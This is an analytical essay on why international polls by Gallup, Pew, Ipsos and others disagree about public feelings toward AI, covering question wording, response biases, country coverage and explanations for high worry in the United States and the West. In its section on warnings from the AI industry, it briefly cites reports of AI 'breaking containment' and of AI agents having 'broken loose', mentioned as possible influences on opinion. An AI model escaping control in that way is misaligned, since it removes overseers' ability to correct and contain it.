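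## How the wording of the question changes the result

Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, while Pew found concern ahead or level in at least 32 of 37. Both results could be true even if the two organisations had polled the same people, because they asked different questions.

### One population, two headlines

In an invented population of 100 people, 50 have both positive and negative feelings about AI, 25 have only positive feelings, 10 have only negative feelings and 15 have neither. On Gallup's yes/no items, 75 people would report a positive feeling (50 plus 25) and 60 a negative one (50 plus 10), a 15-point lead for positive feelings.

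Now suppose Pew asks the same people whether they are more concerned than excited. Of the 50 with mixed feelings, 20 lean towards concern, 5 lean towards excitement and 25 lean neither way. The 10 with only negative feelings are all more concerned. Of the 25 with only positive feelings, 10 are excited and the other 15 are curious but not excited. Pew would find twice as many people more concerned (30) as more excited (15).

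| Group | People | Positive on yes/no items | Negative on yes/no items | More excited | More concerned | Equally, or no answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both kinds of feeling | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Only positive | 25 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Only negative | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 60 | 15 | 30 | 55 |

The reversal depends on assuming both that most of the leaners in the mixed group lean towards concern and that many people with only positive feelings aren't excited. Concern and excitement would have tied if the 25 leaners had split evenly, or if all 25 people with only positive feelings had been excited.

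The 50 people with mixed feelings count on both sides of Gallup's comparison, so they cancel out. The 15-point lead is the 25 people with only positive feelings minus the 10 with only negative ones, and the same subtraction gives the lead in any country. If press reports describe Gallup's counting rule correctly, the 34 countries are those where people with only positive feelings outnumber people with only negative feelings. Even where people with mixed feelings are the largest group, they don't affect which side leads in Gallup's comparison, though they can decide the result of Pew's question.

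The word "outweighs" in Diego-Rosell's summary, "AI optimism outweighs concern", is slightly misleading because Gallup didn't ask anyone to weigh one feeling against the other. Chalfant's statement that more adults express positive feelings than negative ones is closer to what Gallup measured.

Google's survey offered no middle answer, so it would give a third result. The 55 people who leaned neither way or didn't answer would have to pick a side. If the 15 who are merely curious chose excitement and the other 40 split evenly, the population would divide 50 to 50, not far from the 53% to 46% that Ipsos found for Google.

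The questions also ask people to react to different things. Pew asks about the "increased use" of AI in daily life, whereas Gallup's definition brings chatbots to mind. Someone who is happy with a chatbot may still be concerned about encountering AI at the bank, at school and at the doctor's. Pew's wording has also changed. Roser notes that in 2021 Pew asked Americans about "artificial intelligence computer programs", after a short definition that mentioned recognising speech and pictures. Pew treats the old and new versions as one trend, but the new wording could explain part of any change since 2021.

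### How many people really feel both

The invented population shows that the headlines can be reconciled, but not that real people are like this. The best published evidence that they are comes from countries where worry was common and positive feelings were even more common.

Antipov reports that 67% of AI-aware adults in the Netherlands were worried about AI. Worry is one of the negative emotions, so at least 67% reported a negative feeling. The Netherlands is not among the three exceptions, so an even larger share must have reported a positive feeling. The two shares add up to more than 134%, so more than 34% of these adults must have reported both positive and negative feelings.

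More than a third of AI-aware Dutch adults had both positive and negative feelings about AI. The true figure is probably higher, because this minimum assumes that everyone had at least one kind of feeling. If 10% had neither, for example, more than 44% would have had both. Sampling error could raise or lower the minimum. If the survey overstated Dutch worry by three points, the minimum would fall to 28%.

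The same calculation gives minimums of 28% for Canada, 26% for the United Kingdom, 22% for New Zealand, 20% for Ireland and 14% for Malta. The minimum falls two points for each one-point drop in worry. Because these figures are only minimums, they don't show that mixed feelings are less common in Malta than in the Netherlands. The calculation doesn't work for the United States, despite its higher level of worry (74%), because the positive share there could be almost any figure below the negative share.

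Results from Canada suggest that the reversal in the invented population also happens in a real one. More than 64% of AI-aware Canadians reported a positive feeling to Gallup, so fewer than 36% reported none. But half of Canadians told Pew that they were more concerned than excited. If the two surveys describe the same public, at least 14% of Canadians have some positive feeling about AI and are still more concerned than excited, like the 20 people in the invented population who have mixed feelings but lean towards concern. The 14% is approximate, because Pew included people who had never heard of AI and Gallup didn't ask them.

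It is tempting to do the same sum with Gallup's medians of 72% and 41%, and conclude that 13% of people in a typical country feel both. That would be a mistake, because the two medians can come from different countries. Consider three invented countries:

- In country A, 90% have positive feelings and 10% negative.
- In country B, 72% have positive feelings and 41% negative.
- In country C, 55% have positive feelings and 43% negative.

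The median positive share is 72% and the median negative share is 41%, as in Gallup's results, and positive feelings are more common than negative ones in all three countries. But only country B must have people who feel both. In A and C, the two shares add up to no more than 100%, so it is possible that nobody feels both, and the median overlap across the three countries could be zero.

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the latest round of its AI Monitor, reports that excitement and nervousness are close to level across 32 countries and that in many cases the same people feel both. Ipsos can see each person's answers, so its statement is better evidence than any calculation from the published totals, which would also be close to level if half the public were excited and the other half nervous. Ipsos does not say how many people "many cases" means.

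### Whether curiosity is a positive feeling

The Ipsos Monitor also suggests that letting people report both positive and negative feelings isn't enough to explain the large positive lead in Gallup's survey. Ipsos lets people report both too, but found near parity. Stanford HAI's *Public opinion* (2026) presents data in the same format, probably from earlier rounds of the Ipsos survey. In those data, the share of people who said AI products make them nervous had risen to 52%, which is higher than Gallup's median for all negative emotions together.

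The Ipsos and Gallup polls differ in the emotions they cover, as well as in their countries and samples. Ipsos compares one positive emotion, excitement, with one negative emotion, nervousness. Gallup's positive share combines several emotions, apparently including curiosity, which was far ahead of the others according to Begeek.

People can be curious about AI without approving of it. A teacher, for example, may be curious about what AI will do to homework because she expects trouble. Counting curiosity as positive is still reasonable, since curiosity draws people towards AI and few who simply hate it would describe themselves as curious about it.

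*Harris Poll finds AI curiosity outpaces trust* (2026), a report on the American local news site Fingerlakes1, similarly describes Americans who use AI regularly but are cautious about its advice and accuracy. In that poll, 48% had a positive view of AI, 26% a negative one and 25% a neutral one. These results conflict with all five American surveys that Roser compared. He included only surveys with random samples, so the wording may not be the only reason for the difference.

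Counting curiosity as a positive feeling could make a large difference to Gallup's results. In the invented population, 15 people feel only curiosity about AI. If Gallup counted curiosity as neutral, the positive share would drop from 75% to 60%, level with the negative share. Negative feelings would lead if curiosity were also the only positive feeling of even one person in the mixed group. In a real country with the median shares of 72% positive and 41% negative, the same change would eliminate the lead if 31% of AI-aware adults had said yes to curiosity and to no other positive emotion.

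It is unknown whether anything like 31% did so. Curiosity probably doesn't fully explain the positive lead in the 25 countries where most AI-aware adults expected AI to improve their daily lives. But at least nine of the 34 countries with a positive lead had no such majority, and their lead could depend heavily on whether Gallup counts curiosity as a positive feeling. Gallup could resolve this by publishing the positive share with and without curiosity.

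### How strong the feelings are

A yes/no question records a passing worry and constant dread as the same answer. The woman in Gallup's test interviews who was 70% hopeful and 30% worried would probably give the same yes/no answers as someone who was 30% hopeful and 70% worried, but Pew's question would put them on opposite sides.

But Pew's question doesn't measure how strongly people feel either, which requires a scale. Roser cites two American polls that used one. In an Ipsos survey from October 2026, 17% of Americans called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". In a Quinnipiac University poll from September, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 38% very concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. A yes/no question would have combined these two groups into one figure of 73%.

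If strong feelings are mostly negative in other countries too, Gallup's count makes the public look more comfortable with AI than it is. A government that relied on the count might underestimate how much opposition a minority can organise. But the evidence that strong feelings are mostly negative comes from the United States, where even mild opinion leans negative. In Kenya or China, the strongest feelings could just as well be enthusiastic.

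### The tendency to say yes

Some people tend to agree with survey items whatever they are about, which survey researchers call acquiescence. This tendency could affect Gallup's yes/no items, but not a question like Pew's, which has no "yes" option. It also varies between countries, so it could in principle distort a comparison of, say, Kenya with Canada.

Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research*, estimated the size of the effect by combining many earlier studies. They compared countries' average scores on largely unrelated scales, such as anxiety, self-esteem, fairness at work and commitment to an employer. If yes-saying strongly affected answers, countries that scored high on one scale would tend to score high on the others. They did, but only slightly. The average correlation was .096, on a scale where 0 means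 no relationship and 1 a perfect one, with a 95% confidence interval from .046 to .146. Fischer and colleagues call the effect "small, but systematic". Squaring the correlation suggests that any two scales share less than 1% of the variation in countries' rankings.

The effect seems much larger in other research. *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, by Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, cites Smith's earlier analysis of seven international surveys, which found that national differences in yes-saying correlated at between .5 and .7 from one survey to another, even though the surveys used different items and samples.

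The two findings are compatible. Each of Smith's estimates averaged answers to many unrelated items, so the effects of subject matter mostly cancelled out and the yes-saying remained. Fischer and colleagues compared one scale at a time, where subject matter affects answers much more than yes-saying does. If single scales correlate at .096, then under the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of averages, averages of 10 such scales should correlate at about .5, and averages of 20 at about .7. So national differences in yes-saying are real and fairly stable, but they have little influence on the answers to any one set of questions.

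Neither study gives the effect in percentage points, and both used rating scales rather than yes/no items. The effect could be larger on Gallup's items, which offer only two answers, because Fischer and colleagues cite research suggesting that yes-saying may increase when people have too few answers to express themselves properly. The topic may also matter, since *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys* (2009) found tentative evidence that response styles such as yes-saying are more likely on subjects of high personal relevance.

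But even a larger effect would barely change Gallup's 34 to 3 result, because a person who says yes to everything is counted as having both positive and negative feelings. Suppose that 10 of the 15 people without feelings in the invented population say yes to every emotion to be agreeable. The positive share rises from 75% to 85% and the negative share from 60% to 70%, so the lead is still 15 points. If yes-saying is equally common in every group, it shrinks the lead a little but can't change which side is ahead. That could happen only if people with negative feelings were especially prone to yes-saying.

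Yes-saying is a bigger problem for estimates of how many people have both positive and negative feelings. In the example, it raises the apparent overlap from 50% to 60%. Smith and colleagues describe a ten-country study that measured yes-saying by how often people agreed with both a positive and a negative version of similar statements. Gallup would interpret a similar pattern, yes to both "happy" and "sad", as mixed feelings. The study found that yes-saying was more common in poorer countries, so the Dutch overlap is probably sound, but a similar figure for a poor country would deserve more caution.

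A wish to please the interviewer could distort the headline result more. Fischer and colleagues treat this as a separate tendency because it depends on what the question is about. If people think the interviewer at their door wants to hear good things about modern technology, they may say yes to "happy" and no to "worried". Both errors would make feelings about AI look more positive, so they wouldn't cancel out.

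Pew's format also has a weakness. Smith and colleagues note that some groups of respondents favour the middle of a scale. "Equally concerned and excited" isn't quite a midpoint, but it may attract the same people, and more of them in some countries than in others. Some of a country's apparent ambivalence about AI could therefore be politeness.

Pollsters can check for yes-saying without adding questions. *Cross-cultural application of a practice-oriented acquiescence measure* proposes a measure simple enough for practical use and applies it to about 236,000 people in 30 countries. Gallup could do something similar because the World Poll covers many unrelated subjects. If people in one country say yes unusually often to questions about food, work and health, Gallup could adjust their answers about AI.

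### Asking the same people both questions

Gallup's format is better for finding out which emotions AI provokes and how many people feel each one. It is also better for detecting mixed feelings, provided Gallup publishes the overlap as well as the two totals. Pew's format is better for finding out which way people lean when they have to weigh the good against the bad, as they might when voting on a new data centre or a law. Neither format is a good measure of how much people care about AI.

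Asking the same people both questions would replace the assumptions in the invented population with data. It would show how people who report both kinds of emotion answer when they have to compare them, and whether people who are only curious call themselves excited. If most people with mixed feelings were more concerned than excited, Gallup's headline would be accurate but a poor guide to the balance of opinion. If they split evenly, and people with only positive feelings mostly chose excitement, asking people to compare their feelings would not be enough to explain Pew's lead for concern. The most likely explanations would then be differences between the samples or Pew's phrase "increased use".

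Gallup could bring back the comparison question it dropped after the test interviews, add a middle answer, and ask it alongside the yes/no items. The order of the questions could affect the results, because a person who has just said yes to "worried" may feel bound to choose "more concerned" next. To check for this, Gallup could randomly assign half the sample to each order and compare the answers.

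## Which people and countries the count leaves out

Gallup's result also depends on who answered its questions and which countries' results it has published so far. The headline of Chalfant's report refers to "adults worldwide", and *Un estudio global revela que la mayoría aún no usa IA* (2026), an article in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reports that optimism prevails in 92% of the countries. That figure is 34 divided by 37, a share of countries that a reader could easily mistake for a share of people.

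### People who had not heard of AI

Gallup asked only adults who had heard of AI how they felt about it, which is reasonable because people who have never heard of AI can't have feelings about it. According to Lau and Nugroho, the awareness question also lets Gallup track how knowledge of AI spreads. But because of the screening, the percentages describe a much larger share of the population in some countries than in others.

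In Malawi, 12% of adults were aware of AI, so only about 120 of 1,000 respondents answered the questions about feelings. If 72% of those aware of AI had a positive feeling, matching the median across the 37 countries, they would make up under 9% of all Malawian adults. Malawi is an extreme case, but awareness was also fairly low in parts of Latin America. RedUSERS's *La IA despierta más optimismo que pesimismo* (2026), an article on an Argentine technology site, reports that 43% of adults in both Ecuador and Colombia had not heard of AI, compared with 19% in Brazil.

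The table applies the 72% to each of these countries to show the effect of awareness alone. It assumes 1,000 interviews per country, and the margins of error are for a share near 50%.

| Country | Aware of AI | People asked about feelings | Margin of error, in points | 72% positive as a share of all adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 96% | 960 | 3.2 | 69% |
| Brazil | 81% | 810 | 3.4 | 58% |
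| Ecuador, Colombia | 57% | 570 | 4.1 | 41% |
| Malawi | 12% | 120 | 8.9 | 9% |

If 72% of people who are aware of AI in a country feel positive about it, those with positive feelings are a majority of all adults only if awareness is above about 69%. Kenya has one of the highest positive shares in the survey, at 87%, but press reports don't give its level of awareness. If awareness there were 55%, fewer than half of all Kenyan adults would have reported a positive feeling.

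Leaving out people who are unaware of AI doesn't change whether positive or negative feelings are more common, though. Counting them as having no feelings would shrink both shares by the same proportion. Chalfant's statement that "more adults" in 34 countries express positive feelings than negative ones is therefore correct even without the words "aware of AI".

The lead of positive over negative feelings could change if people unaware of AI learned about it and formed opinions. Suppose positive feelings lead by 31 points among AI-aware adults in a country. If awareness were as low as in Malawi, that lead would be less than 4 points among all adults, and it would disappear if negative feelings led by just over 4 points among the unaware. At Colombia's level of awareness, negative feelings would have to lead by about 41 points among the unaware to erase it. At Brazil's level, the lead would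 survive even if every unaware person developed only negative feelings. Half of the 37 countries have awareness of 81% or more, so the unaware could reverse the result only in countries with low awareness or a narrow lead.

There is some reason to expect people who have never heard of AI to be less positive about it. In its 25-country survey, Pew Research Center found that older people, women, people with less education and people who use the internet less often were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited. Many people who have never heard of AI presumably belong to at least one of these groups. Pew asked everyone about their concern and excitement, including the median of 14% who had heard nothing at all about AI (Pew Research Center, 2025). This avoids leaving them out, but it means some answers come from people reacting to a phrase they have just heard for the first time.

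Gallup's results included people who had heard of AI but never used it. In Malawi, only 3% of adults had used AI, so about 90 of the 120 people who answered were nonusers. Gallup's test interviews had suggested that nonusers can give reasoned answers, but press reports don't mention whether the full survey confirmed this.

### Which leads could be due to chance

The margin of error for a share near 50% is roughly 98 divided by the square root of the number of people who answered. That is about 3 points for 1,000 people and about 9 for Malawi's 120. These figures assume that Gallup picked each person independently. Where it picks clusters of households, each extra interview adds less information because neighbours are often alike. Weighting also increases the uncertainty. If clustering and weighting together raised the variance by half, Malawi's margin would be about 11 points.

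The lead has its own margin of error, which depends on how many people have only positive or only negative feelings. If 25% of those who answered had only positive feelings and 10% had only negative ones, the lead would be 15 points. Without allowing for clustering, its margin of error would be about 4 points with 810 answers and about 10 points with 120. A 5-point lead would therefore probably be real in Brazil but could easily be due to chance in Malawi.

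Press reports don't give Malawi's lead of positive over negative feelings, but another result there suggests caution. RedUSERS reports that only people in Malawi, Egypt and Bangladesh were less likely than Americans to expect AI to help their country. In the United States 36% expected this, so in Malawi fewer than about 43 of the 120 people did. Malawi and Bangladesh are still among the 34 countries with more positive than negative feelings.

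Press reports don't include both the positive and negative shares for any one country, so we can't tell from them how many of the 34 leads exceed the margin of error. The median shares were 72% positive and 41% negative, which guarantees only one lead of at least 31 points. At least 19 of the 37 countries had a positive share of 72% or more, and at least 19 had a negative share of 41% or less, so at least one country must have had both. There are probably many other wide leads, because otherwise the countries with the most positive feelings would also tend to have the most negative ones.

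Gallup's *Country Data Set Details* gives the sample size, dates, interview method, exclusions and margin of error for each country in the World Poll. Its February 2026 edition came out before the AI interviews began. A later edition could cover those interviews, but a margin of error calculated for a full national sample would be too small for questions that only AI-aware adults answered.

### The first 37 countries

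Press reports name 21 of the 37 countries:

- **Asia and the Pacific:** Bangladesh, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Vietnam
- **Middle East and North Africa:** Egypt, Israel and Palestine
- **Sub-Saharan Africa:** Kenya, Malawi and Nigeria
- **Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Ecuador and the United States
- **Europe:** Bulgaria, Ireland, Malta, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

The reports don't explain why Gallup published these countries first. Most likely, it had finished interviewing there by July. If so, the list reflects Gallup's schedule. The 37 countries are not a random sample of the 140 or more that the survey will eventually cover, so the proportion with more positive than negative feelings may be different among the rest.

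The count leaves out India, Australia and Malaysia. It also appears to leave out Germany and France, since Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell told Gault that he had not seen results for them. Pew's surveys give some idea of how these omissions might bias the count. Australia had the highest share of mainly concerned people in Pew's 2026 survey. Malaysia and France were also in that survey, and neither is among the few countries where excitement was ahead, according to press reports. The evidence for Germany and India is weaker. Pew included both in 2025, when the mainly excited were not the largest group in any country, but that doesn't show whether concern or excitement was ahead in either.

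The missing countries probably lean towards concern on Pew's question, but so do most of the countries Gallup counted as positive. The United States, Brazil and Canada came closest to Australia's level of concern in Pew's survey, and of those three, only the United States had more negative than positive feelings in Gallup's. Australia could therefore fall on either side. Adding all five missing countries would bring the count to between 34 of 42 (81%), if all were negative, and 39 of 42 (93%), if all were positive.

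Rich Western countries are at least as well represented in the count as in the full World Poll. Antipov puts seven of the 37 countries in that group (19%), and roughly two dozen of the World Poll's 140 countries could be described as rich and Western (about 17%). The first batch seems to lack large countries in continental Europe. Negative feelings outnumbered positive ones in only one of the seven Western countries, so if the remaining Western countries follow the same pattern, they will add just two or three countries to the negative side.

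### Counting countries and counting people

China has about 1.4 billion inhabitants and Malta a little over half a million, but each counts as one of the 34. A country also counts the same whether positive feelings lead by a little or a lot. The count is therefore a poor measure of how most people feel, though it is a reasonable measure of how common the pattern is among countries.

Population weighting would give each country influence in proportion to its number of adults. In one respect this would make the result less positive. The three exceptions have about 470 million inhabitants between them, and the other 18 countries named in press reports have about 2.4 billion. The exceptions therefore account for about one in six people in the 21 named countries, but only one in 12 of the 37 countries. (The 16 unnamed countries would bring the one in six down somewhat.)

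Weighting countries by population would probably raise the average positive share, because China's was 90%. If China had 40% of the population of the 37 countries, and the positive share averaged 72% in the rest, the weighted average would be about 79%. Wide leads would also count for more than narrow ones, whereas the count of 34 countries treats them the same. The calculation would have to either treat people who had never heard of AI as having no feelings about it or include only people who had heard of it.

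A weighted average would have problems too, because about 1,000 interviews in China would determine much of the result. If Chinese respondents were reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes, the "world" figure would overstate positive feeling. The figure would also be of little use without India. India has roughly seven times as many people as Australia, Malaysia, Germany and France combined, so leaving it out affects a weighted average far more than a count of countries, where it would matter no more than Malaysia.

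Both methods reduce each country to a single figure, though most of the disagreement about AI may be within countries. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed a 2024 survey of 29 countries that asked about driverless cars, robotic surgery and AI taking over jobs. Differences between countries explained only about 5% to 7% of the variation in people's attitudes, and the rest was among people living in the same country.

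National differences could still matter. If 72% of people across many countries had a positive feeling, and differences between countries explained 6% of the variation, national shares would typically be about 11 points above or below the average, so some countries could have shares near 50% and others near 90%. Answers to Gallup's questions about feelings may also vary more between countries than answers on the three subjects that Bautista and colleagues studied. But even in a country with a 72% positive share, 28% of AI-aware adults reported no positive feeling, and counting the country as one of the 34 leaves them out.

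### Releases since September

Gallup doesn't appear to have added any countries as of early December 2026, so the count is still 34 of 37. The newer items on Gallup's page of AI research are about AI at work.

The remaining countries could lower the 92% considerably, but they are less likely to bring it to 50% or less. If the final survey covers 140 countries, that would require negative feelings to lead or tie in at least 70 of them. Gallup has found three such countries so far, so 67 of the remaining 103, or about two in three, would have to show the same result.

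## Why worry is highest in the United States and other Western countries

Gallup found the most worry about AI in the United States, where 74% of AI-aware adults said they were worried. According to Antipov, the next six countries were the Netherlands (67%), Canada (64%), the United Kingdom (63%), New Zealand (61%), Ireland (60%) and Malta (57%). All seven figures are far above 41%, the 37-country median for all negative emotions combined.

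Positive feelings were still more common than negative ones in six of the seven countries. The exception was the United States, one of only three countries in the poll where they were not. The positive share in the Netherlands must be close to or above the international median, so the Dutch stand out for how many of them worry rather than for a clear lack of positive feelings. An explanation of Western opinion has to account for the worry in particular.

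### The "Paradox of the Worried West"

Daily use of AI in these seven countries is well above the average elsewhere, and Gallup calls this combination of high worry and frequent use the "Paradox of the Worried West." It is a paradox only if using AI is expected to reduce worry. Both could result from the large amount of office work in rich economies, which gives people a reason to use AI and also a reason to fear that it will replace them.

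The label "Western" fits the ranking very well. Antipov counts seven rich Western countries in the first batch, and they are the seven most worried. If worry were unrelated to being Western, this would happen in about one of every 10 million rankings. The calculation assumes that Gallup decided which countries were Western before it saw the results, but Gallup had little room to adjust the group afterwards because few people would dispute the label for any of the seven. The main borderline case is Israel, a rich country that some would call Western. Counting it would put one Western country outside the top seven.

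Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell went further, telling Gault that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". But Pew found as much concern in Brazil as in the United States. Brazil was not among the seven most worried countries in Gallup's poll, but press reports list only those seven, so it could be eighth with 56%.

In Public First's June 2026 poll, by contrast, Brazil was among the four countries with the most positive views on whether AI would make society better, along with Nigeria, Vietnam and India (GZERO Media, 2026). Many Brazilians may be uneasy about AI in their daily lives but hopeful about what it will do for society. Whether Brazil counts as a worried country depends on which of these a poll asks about.

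South Korea is wealthy but showed little concern about AI in Pew's surveys, which supports Gallup's description of the worried countries as "Western" rather than "rich". Japan supports it less, because concerned respondents were clearly the larger group there in Google's survey. Press reports don't name Japan or South Korea among Gallup's first 37 countries, so Singapore may be the only rich East Asian country in the data behind the claim that worry is uniquely Western.

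Another possibility is that the pattern is mainly Anglo-American. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey by Mandate in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. When asked about AI's merits, between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know. Gallup's ranking is compatible with this view, since English is a main or official language in six of the seven most worried countries. But the exception, the Netherlands, ranks second, and Gallup has not yet published results for the large countries of continental Europe.

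Other polls found high levels of worry in parts of Europe. In Pew's 2025 survey, Italy was the only country to match the American level of concern, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Public First found that France came right after the United States and Canada in negative views, ahead of the United Kingdom and Germany. When the polling company YouGov asked people in 17 markets how they felt about AI's growing role in everyday life, 27% of the French chose "concerned", as did 26% of Americans and 25% of Britons. The lower European figure in Mandate's survey may reflect its question, because people can believe that AI has done little harm so far and still worry about the future.

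YouGov's results also show that a country's ranking can depend heavily on the word a poll uses. "Concerned" was most common in three rich Western countries, but "cautious" was most common in Indonesia (34%) and Poland (33%). Gallup asked about worry, which is closer to concern than to caution.

In the countries Gallup has covered so far, high worry is typical of the rich West but not unique to it.

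### What other polls find in the United States

The American result doesn't depend on Gallup's method. Roser compared five surveys, conducted between March and October 2026 with 1,320 to 3,488 respondents each, and negative views led in all of them. Quinnipiac University called random telephone numbers, while the other four organisations used randomly recruited online panels, so an interviewer's presence evidently doesn't determine whether negative views lead.

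The size of the negative lead varies a lot, however. Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm and 34% more good. In a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 39% said more harm, 9% more good and 52% "equal amounts of harm and good". Quinnipiac apparently offered no such middle answer, and its results were 25 points higher for good and 16 points higher for harm. The comparison is rough, because the polls were about two months apart and worded differently, but it suggests that Americans who choose a middle answer aren't mostly pessimists and, if anything, lean slightly towards expecting more good.

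Concern is also common in both American parties. Roser reports that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. The Republican share is about the same as the share among all Canadians.

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives Pew's full American series. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9%. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when it jumped from 38% to 52%, so Pew's different wording in 2021 can't explain the jump. Concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since then.

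Bentley and Gallup's results have changed more than Pew's in recent years. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Only the Bentley-Gallup series shows opinion improving in between, possibly because Pew asks how people feel about AI, while Bentley and Gallup ask them to judge its effect on society. Neither series shows Americans more comfortable with AI now than in 2023, although more of them say they know about it. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, 70% called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024.

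Worry rose sharply among young adults in both series. In Pew's surveys, concern among Americans under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. In the Bentley-Gallup surveys, the share of that age group who saw more harm than good rose from 27% to 47% over the same period.

### Fear for jobs

Many Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Pew's survey, 71% thought it would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, 79% expected fewer jobs within 10 years, up from 73% in 2025.

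Pew's figures by age allow a rough test of whether fear for jobs is causing the general concern. The table uses McClain and Park's figures to compare how the two answers changed between 2024 and 2026.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 to 2026 | Change | More concerned than excited, 2024 to 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 61% to 73% | +12 | 39% to 55% | +16 |
| 30–49 | 66% to 74% | +8 | 47% to 51% | +4 |
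| 50–64 | 69% to 72% | +3 | 56% to 47% | −9 |
| 65 and over | 58% to 63% | +5 | 59% to 59% | 0 |

The more an age group's expectation of job losses rose, the more its general concern rose. This is consistent with fear for jobs driving concern among the young, but it isn't strong proof. With only four groups, the rankings on the two measures would match by chance one time in 24, and some of the smaller changes are within sampling error.

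Fear for jobs is probably an important reason why young Americans have become more negative about AI, but it does not explain American opinion as a whole. Americans aged 65 and over were the least likely to expect job losses in 2026 but the most likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Most are retired, so something other than their own jobs must worry them. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell by nine points even though slightly more of them expected job losses.

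Stan (2026) reports in *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* that the European Commission has found the same fear among younger European workers.

The jobs explanation works less well for differences between countries. South Koreans are even more likely than Americans to expect job losses, yet few of them are mainly concerned about AI. The 29-country survey that Bautista and colleagues analysed asked about worry rather than expectations, which is closer to Gallup's question. On average, about 60% worried that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs in the next 10 years. The share was 68% in the United States, but it ranged from about 43% in Finland, a rich Western country, to 82% in the Philippines, a poorer Asian one.

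A stronger welfare state might explain why Finns worry less about jobs than Americans do. But unemployed people in the Netherlands also get generous support, and the Dutch were second in Gallup's ranking of worry about AI.

Bautista and colleagues also found that Americans' discomfort with robotic surgery was close to the international average, though they were more uneasy than average about driverless cars. South Koreans and the Japanese were more comfortable than most with both. So Americans don't dislike all automation, and South Koreans may accept the technology even though they expect it to eliminate jobs.

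### Warnings from AI researchers and companies

Gault suggests that Americans may worry because people in the AI industry keep telling them that the technology could end all life on Earth. Much of the world's AI comes from the United States, and companies often release it there first, so Americans are likely to hear these warnings early and often. Many Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival, which suggests the warnings have reached the public.

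The explanation could also account for why so many English-speaking countries are near the top of Gallup's ranking, because people there follow American news without translation. The Netherlands would fit too, since most Dutch people read English well. But if reading English is enough, the explanation should also apply to Singapore, where English is the main language of government and schooling, yet 89% felt positively about AI.

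The timing is a bigger problem, because Gallup finished its interviews in July, while Gault, writing in late September, refers to warnings from "the past few months" and to news of AI "breaking containment". Horváth points out that Pew's international interviews ended in mid-May, before the news that OpenAI's AI agents had broken loose. He thinks that news made concern more prominent in public debate. Pew's American survey in late June found concern at 52%, only two points higher than a year earlier. The recent warnings may have raised worry since these surveys, but they can't explain much of what Gallup measured.

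Earlier warnings about AI might explain the high level of worry in the United States. American concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Because the two events came so close together, Pew's yearly figures can't show whether people were reacting to the warnings or to the technology itself.

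How much people hear about AI doesn't seem to determine how much they worry about it. АПН reports that more than half of adults in Singapore, Japan, Germany and several other countries had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 48% in the United States and 47% in Canada. But people in Singapore may hear mostly about useful products while Americans hear about disasters. Testing this would require comparing the content of each country's news with changes in opinion there.

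By October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). This is equally consistent with the view that warnings have had an effect and with the jobs explanation, because people who fear for their work also have a reason to want AI to slow down.

### Low trust in government and business

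People may worry more about a powerful technology if they don't trust those in charge of it. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI and 47% did not. The explanation fits the countries with the least and most trust. In Greece, where only 22% trusted their country to regulate AI, about half were mainly concerned about it, compared with 19% in India.

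The United States fits this pattern less well. Americans were twice as likely as Greeks to trust their country on AI, but about equally likely to be mainly concerned. Low trust in government may add to American worry, but it can't be the only reason.

Americans trust business even less, with only 27% telling Bentley and Gallup that they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41% in a year. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose by a similar amount, from 36% to 47%.

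These two changes are probably related, but it is hard to say which caused the other. People who lose trust in AI companies may start to see their products as harmful, but people who see a product as harmful are also likely to lose trust in the company that sells it. The longer trend also weakens the explanation slightly, because trust in business was lower in 2023 than in 2026, yet almost the same share of Americans saw more harm than good in both years.

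Low trust is still the explanation that best fits Americans who find AI useful but worry about it, because they can like the tool and still fear what companies will do with it. Similar evidence from the Netherlands or New Zealand, where worry is also high, would make this explanation more convincing for the West as a whole.

### Higher hopes in poorer countries

People in poorer countries may also see more to gain. GZERO Media reports that optimism in the developing countries in Public First's poll often went together with an expectation of economic benefits from AI. It describes Nigeria, which had the most positive views, as having a young workforce comfortable with technology and a quickly digitizing economy. A person with no doctor nearby may also gain more from a chatbot's medical advice than someone who can see a doctor the same day.

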